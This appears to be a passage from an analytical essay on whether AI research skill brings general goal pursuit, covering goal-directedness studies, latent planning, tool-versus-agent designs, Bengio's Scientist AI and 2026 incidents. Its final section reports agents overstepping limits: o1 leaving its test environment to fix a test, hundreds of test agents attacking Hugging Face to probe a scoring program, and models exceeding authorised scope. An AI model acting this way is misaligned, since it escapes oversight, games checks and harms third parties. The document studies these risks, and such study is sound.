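The model's agent score also sometimes changed while its scores on the usual pretraining tests hardly did. *APTBench* (2025) had likewise argued that general tests miss a base model's potential as an agent. The mismatch would be hard to explain if general reasoning were all an agent needed. But the model may only have become better at keeping track of a long log, not at pursuing goals.

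### Measuring goal pursuit apart from skill

An agent's success mixes how able it is with how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its skills:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

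In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly inaccurate. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill, tested separately, should allow an average of 17 cm. If its towers average 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.7, because it gained 1.4 of the possible 2 cm. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

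The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved gathering information, comparing arrangements of blocks and building the chosen one. Most models did not fully use their skills, even with no more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Encouragement such as "really go for it" helped one model, but it still did not fully use its skills.

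The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. This ranking also mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, so the measure seems to capture something stable. The measure was not closely related to skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when it first had to work out what to build.

This doesn't refute the idea that ability and goal pursuit go together, because Everitt and colleagues deliberately removed skill from their measure. What remains is closer to effort than to goal-directed ability. A model that can plan but gives up early has ability it isn't using. The same may have been true of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which stopped with more than half their budget unspent. These findings count against the idea that a capable model will always use all its ability and resources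 to reach a goal, but they don't show that a model could do good research without being able to plan for results.

A low score could also mean that a model can do each part of a task but can't combine them. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together, and that longer text in the prompt didn't explain the drop. They tested only post-trained models, which might have taken few measurements because their training rewarded short answers. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, so their measure can't detect a fixed goal that nobody asked for.

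Examining a model's internal activity may help when its behaviour is ambiguous. An agent that keeps failing, for example, may lack skill rather than a goal. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of an agent's actions with attempts to read information about its goal from the network's activity. Changes that left the task equally hard had little effect on the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals did affect it.

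### Whether larger models are more coherent

Another way to look for goals is to study mistakes. Suppose Alice asks a model the same question 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it may be pursuing the wrong aim, or it may have learned something false. If its wrong answers are all different, no single aim is likely to explain them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by dividing error into two parts:

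error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate.

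Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their mistakes on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to predict the steps of a program that was searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. These transformers learned only to predict the next token in a record of goal pursuit, so they are closer to base models than the models in the other tests. Larger transformers were better at heading for the right point and at staying on course, but heading for the right point improved faster with size, so more of their remaining error came from variance.

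Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes further than their measurements, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when the model's answers vary less. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an incoherence of 25%. A larger model with 0.05 of each has an incoherence of 50%, although its variance is half as large.

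The tests also had clear right answers that the developers had presumably trained the models to give, so there was little reason to expect the models to pursue some other goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. Inconsistent answers to exam questions are weak evidence of whether a model would take different routes to the same goal.

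The results are also compatible with Soares's argument, which is about systems that succeed at long tasks, not ones that drift off course. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but a researcher can't usually average several six-month projects. To make models reliable enough for such projects, developers would have to remove much of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found.

### Planning inside the network

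The strongest evidence for a shared ability would be an internal mechanism that a model uses both for research and for pursuing goals in other settings. Nobody has found one, but researchers have found small pieces of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a network as planning only if it represents something it will write later, and that representation both causes it to write the thing and shapes the words in between to prepare for it.

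Being able to predict a future word from a network's activity isn't enough to show that the model planned it. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, its next numbers are easy to predict even if it hasn't planned them. Earlier researchers had found signs in a network's activity of which animal would later appear in a story. But when Hanna and Ameisen copied that activity from one prompt to another, the animal from the first prompt appeared in fewer than 10% of the new stories.

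Their simplest test asked models to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". They compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest two always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right. They also found patterns of activity inside the models that represented the coming word. Switching these patterns off made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them made the models better. Some of the smaller models also had such patterns but used them less effectively.

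Planning over longer stretches was much weaker. When writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the larger models had often picked up the needed sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced this sound, the rhyme changed in about 40% of cases, but the rest of the line did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original line had. Hanna and Ameisen recount that Anthropic researchers found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After a line about grabbing a carrot, that model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it.

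The mechanisms also differed from task to task. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan case by case, starting with the cases that most reduce their prediction error, instead of acquiring a general ability. This doesn't fit well with the idea that one skill serves research and every other goal, though grammar and rhyme are very different from a research project. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly found that information about later text became easier to detect inside larger models from three families, but that only some of the models used it to generate text.

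Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used models that had already been through post-training, so the growth in planning with size does not by itself show what pretraining contributed. They suggest that pretraining might encourage planning only weakly, because a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an" in its training text. In reinforcement learning on its own output, it would have to continue from its mistake. By this argument, a larger base model may plan further ahead, but training a model on its own output encourages planning more strongly.

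## Whether goal pursuit learned for research stays within the research task

If some kind of training gives a model the planning ability that research requires, the model might plan its experiments carefully without ever planning how to get hold of someone else's computers. Gillen and mattmacdermott spent most of their dialogue on this possibility, using the example of a six-month project that runs short of GPUs. Both were willing to assume that the system could work out how to take some from a server it had no permission to use, but they disagreed about whether it would try.

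### Skill built from combined habits

Gillen at first thought mattmacdermott was describing a planner with a built-in rule against taking GPUs. He thought such a system could exist and keep its rule, but he expected that instilling the right rule would be about as hard for developers as instilling the right goal.

mattmacdermott had something looser in mind. Suppose a model learns by imitating researchers. It picks up their tactics and also the skill of combining tactics in new ways. It might pair Alice's method of switching off neurons with a statistical test from genetics, which nobody had tried before. When it ran short of GPUs, it might move to a smaller network, because researchers often do. If taking over a server is not among the tactics it combines, the idea never comes up, and the model needs no rule against it.

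He also distinguished the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its goal pursuit. A system could choose chess moves by looking ahead, yet tell jokes by repeating ones it had read, with no regard for their effect. Similarly, it could know a great deal about breaking into servers but plan only about experiments. He imagined developers taking a model with broad knowledge and training it further on machine-learning research. It would get good at pursuing research goals and might discover strategies that people don't use, including some that its developers disliked. They would catch and penalise some of the strategies they disliked and miss others. The resulting system could still be "superhumanly useful without being extremely dangerous".

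mattmacdermott offered this as a story that might come true, not as a forecast. He thought that such stories were enough to cast doubt on the claim that research requires a very general kind of goal pursuit.

### The habit of finding what is missing

Gillen accepted that weak systems can have knowledge without using it to pursue a goal, but expected this to stop as systems became more general. His main reason was a habit he considers central to research, that of noticing you lack some knowledge, getting it and using it in your plan. Alice does this when she can't interpret a neuron and looks for a paper on similar ones. A system that produces results new to humanity must have practised this habit in thousands of different settings. Gillen found it strange that such a system would look for useful knowledge everywhere except in what it already knew about servers.

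mattmacdermott replied that a model's knowledge can be available in one setting and not in another. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, yet fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. He doubted that training a model to act as an agent would remove such gaps. Gillen agreed that some knowledge is harder to retrieve, but thought that the methods of looking for it were general. A system can list a hundred related things, or consider where an answer might be found, whatever it is looking for. It might need time to work out a plan for getting GPUs, but it would start looking for one.

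Gillen considered the crux to be how far research departs from what a system has already seen. He said he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel six-month project that differ more from the training data than the plan for getting GPUs does. He argued that a system that can handle those parts should be able to handle that plan too. mattmacdermott had no refutation and said he needed to think about it.

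The argument is strongest as a claim about ability. The web contains many accounts of people breaking into computers and none of a discovery that nobody has made yet, so the system would probably find it easier to think of the break-in than the discovery. Whether it would go through with the break-in also depends on what training rewarded and penalised, which distance from the training data doesn't measure. Both men also admitted that "different" needs a definition based on how networks generalise, which neither could supply.

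### What improves when a system gets better at planning

This disagreement stemmed from another about what makes a system better at reaching goals. mattmacdermott compared two chess programs that both search through possible moves. One scores positions with a few hand-written rules, and the other has learned to score them very well. The second is much better at winning, though its search is no more goal-directed. He thought language models might become good researchers in the same way, by memorising better judgements and habits that together amount to pursuing a goal. If so, their skill might be weak wherever they lacked good habits.

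Gillen answered that memorised judgement helps least when something unexpected happens, and that research is full of unexpected obstacles. He had noticed that language models given an easy version of a well-known riddle often tried to answer the familiar version. People can plan around an obstacle they have never seen, and he thought models mostly lacked this ability. He allowed that models like o1 might gain it by reasoning in writing, but the written reasoning would then be a second process running on top of the network, and nobody could predict that process's behaviour from how a network handles single tokens.

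Hanna and Ameisen found that networks use separate mechanisms to plan grammar and rhyme, which fits mattmacdermott's view better. But this evidence covers only planning over a few words. A six-month project would depend mostly on written plans, and a model can write plans about servers as easily as about neurons.

### Whether limits on a goal would last

Even if training produced a system that pursued goals only in some contexts, Gillen doubts it would stay that way. He compares it to a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays and so passes up free money. On Wednesday, this person is annoyed about it and tries to change. He thinks competent research needs at least some long-term goals, which give a system a reason to merge or remove goals that get in their way.

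The comparison works only if the goal on Wednesday also covers what happens on Tuesday. A system that cares about finishing Alice's project has no obvious reason to mind how it behaves in someone else's project next year, though it does have a reason to mind anything that holds it back on Alice's, including its own reluctance to take GPUs. Gillen's argument therefore better supports the claim that restraint might weaken during a long project than the claim that goals from separate projects would merge.

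mattmacdermott tried to show with three thought experiments that a model can be good at pursuing a goal while something other than a goal limits how it does so. In the first, developers train a capable model to output only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". He was more than 80% confident that it would usually learn a simple separate rule, and would not start planning how to produce the word. Gillen came to agree about single words, but remained unsure about longer behaviour.

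In the second example, the model must never use the letter "g" in its written reasoning. mattmacdermott expected it to drift away from techniques with names like "graph aggregation", simply because they would come up less often. Gillen thought this might happen when a problem had many solutions. When there was only one, he expected the model to work around the missing letter, because failing would have lost it too much reward in training.

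The third is closest to the GPU example. Developers reward a model for good results and for ideas that GPT-4 grades as close to the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. mattmacdermott thought the model would come to overlook some effective strategies without having any goal of avoiding them. Gillen replied that after six months of reading other people's research, the model might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and practise having them. A habit of not thinking about other people's servers could disappear in the same way. Gillen thought the style would last much longer if it were one of the model's aims.

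In the comments under his dialogue with mattmacdermott, Gillen tried to state the strongest version of the other side's view. On this view, training might teach a model "things a person wouldn't do" as deeply as it teaches planning, and this pattern might override planning when the two conflict, even if that made the model somewhat less capable. Gillen considered reflection the biggest threat to such a pattern. He guessed that mattmacdermott would want to train models not to reflect, using examples in which a model carries on without reflecting even when it would obviously help.

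A commenter hoped for a middle range, in which a system plans well enough to be useful but doesn't examine conflicts among its instructions. As a human example, the commenter described an accountant who works for the Nazis for 40 years and thinks only about accounting. Gillen was unconvinced, because difficult research involves failing and occasionally rethinking the strategy. The commenter then suggested letting a system rethink its methods while preventing it from questioning anything above a certain level. Gillen thought this was possible in principle, but only for someone who understood the network's internals in depth. In Gillen's view, ordinary training would not produce a block that still held after the system had spent six months on a problem that the block made impossible to solve.

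Kirgis and colleagues' agents stuck to their early choices and produced two rejected papers, which suggests that too little rethinking might harm research. Nobody had deliberately limited the agents' reflection, so the results don't show whether a well-placed limit could hold. But they make it seem less likely that developers could suppress most rethinking and still get good research.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

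An older proposal would avoid the problem by keeping the system from acting. Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide. He called this a *tool*, unlike an *agent*, which would carry out the best action itself. A research tool would recommend Alice's next experiment and explain why, and she would choose whether to run it.

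In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is speed. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only make the process twice as fast. In research, the effect depends on how long the experiments take. If each experiment runs for 99 hours and a person needs one hour to approve it, removing the approval step would save only 1% of the time. It would save half the time if the experiment and the approval took ten minutes each.

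Gwern's second reason is that a system learns better if it can act. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. An AI could likewise choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment would be most informative. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as the tool.

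This is a strong case that choosing experiments involves pursuing a goal, but a weaker one that the goal pursuit would spread beyond the research task. A program that assigns patients to three treatments chooses each assignment for the information it is likely to produce, but it will never take over another hospital's computers, because its only options are the three treatments. The danger Gillen describes comes from systems that can also invent new options.

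Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes splitting the work among many narrow AI services. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, different services might be good at different AI research problems, and human researchers would combine their results into something new. On this account, someone could in theory automate every part of AI research, but it would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. That prediction now looks wrong, since the AI Scientist and later systems have attempted much the same thing. The review says Drexler still expected someone to build a dangerous agent eventually, and hoped that by then powerful services could help people deal with it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents.

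Good advice from a tool may lead people to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses the resources available. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may give it control. If Alice asked how to interpret 10,000 neurons by June, a tool might correctly answer that she should let it run the experiments. The tool could give this answer without having a goal of gaining control, but it would become an agent once she followed the advice.

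### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed recent version of the tool proposal is the *Scientist AI*, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). It would have two parts, neither of them designed to bring about any outcome. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

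Given Alice's notes, a base model predicts what she would write next, while a Scientist AI would treat the notes as evidence that Alice *wrote* that a neuron stores dates, then estimate separately whether it does. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, so in the long term they would train the Scientist AI from scratch instead of adapting an ordinary language model. Even if the Scientist AI became an excellent researcher, that would not show that scaling up a base model is enough to produce one.

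In July 2026 LawZero published a formal argument that training such a predictor would be unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be *consequence-invariant*. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, for what happens after people use its answers. If an answer changes the world, the result can enter the data for a later training run, but only as one more fact to explain. Their main bound is

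probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of training error, some share of the possible predictors is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, before accounting for how training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. In a hypothetical example, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

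The argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan required wrong answers to 20 separate safety questions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one flaw in the network could make all 20 answers wrong at once, the probability might be closer to 1%. They acknowledge that the bound becomes weak if dangerous errors line up with changes that hardly affect training error. They suggest checking C by testing whether the signals that guide training, such as gradients, can distinguish stand-ins for dangerous predictors from other predictors with similar error.

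LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. LawZero was already working on such agents. The paper also lists what a system for separating claims from facts must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm, which is an important practical gap.

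### Who chooses the experiments

A predictor can help choose experiments if someone asks it which would be most informative. Suppose Alice thinks a neuron is equally likely to store dates or to handle numbers in general. Switching it off and testing the network on dates wouldn't help her decide, because the results should get worse under both theories. Testing the network on prices would be better. If it has a 10% chance of getting worse at prices under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, the test would cut her uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits on average. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the experiment's *information gain*.

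Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose experiments with high information gain. To create practice examples, the system would pick a possible experiment and a theory, then sample a result that the theory predicts. People would then carry out or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the data. Claude Opus 5's success at ranking machine-learning experiments suggests that prediction can be very useful for choosing experiments, although that model had been post-trained.

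Choosing an experiment for what it will reveal is already goal-directed by Gillen's definition, since the system selects actions for their expected results. Bengio and colleagues reply to this objection that the whole system may need to act, but the predictor doesn't. They say people or openly readable code can make the choices, using criteria that others can inspect. If a trained part chooses which tools to use, better predictions should be its only measure of success. They accept that their argument would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor on the consequences of its own actions.

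Their reply concedes the LessWrong footnote's point about ability, because the complete system still has to pursue a goal. It disputes that the goal has to sit inside a network where nobody can read it. That difference could matter a great deal for safety, but someone still has to make the choices that Kirgis and colleagues' agents made badly. Information gain can rank experiments once there are theories to compare, but it can't determine which question is worth months of Alice's time. And if her tool has been damaged, someone has to think to check whether it works.

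An experiment on a thousand extra GPUs would often be more informative than one on the GPUs Alice has, so a system that considered only information gain would favour it. Bengio and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that a system might tamper with the sources of its information. They would exclude such options from the experiments it can consider and have a second copy of the Scientist AI check proposals for harm. The restraint would then come from limits that people had set and could remove, rather than from the predictor's lack of goals. Bengio and colleagues also warn that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, following its advice and feeding the results back to it.

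### The incidents of 2026

AI companies have built agents that can act for long periods with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is o1, which left its test environment to repair a broken test.

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents in a supposedly isolated setting. About 700 of them left the assigned test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

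METR's reading fits Gillen's account quite closely. The agents lacked knowledge that would help with their task, and they looked for it somewhere they had no permission to be. The reading also fits mattmacdermott's account. The test was about hacking, so breaking into a computer was already among the agents' tactics, and they didn't have to carry a habit from research into an unrelated field. The incident is strong evidence that agents can overstep the limits of a task in pursuit of its goal, but much weaker evidence that an agent studying neurons would do the same when it ran short of GPUs.

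Kirgis and colleagues' research agents, by contrast, left much of their own budget unspent, so it is very unlikely that they were trying to acquire more resources. Gillen could reply that the agents were not yet good enough at research to count as the systems he means, and the rejection of their papers would support that reply.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The other runs had none, as we would expect if the agents usually pursued goals only by permitted means. But agents have no reason to break limits when permitted means are enough, so the relevant rate is the one among runs where breaking the limits would have helped. Even 8% is a lot for a company that runs many agents. If each run independently had that chance of an unsanctioned action, there would be about a 99% chance of at least one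 in 50 runs.

In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). We can infer little from this decision about why the model overstepped. A model can exceed its instructions because it pursues the user's goal too hard, misunderstands what it may do, or has some other aim, and only the last would suggest a fixed goal. Astra had also been trained with reinforcement learning, like o1 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so its behaviour can't show what a base model able to do research would do in the same position.
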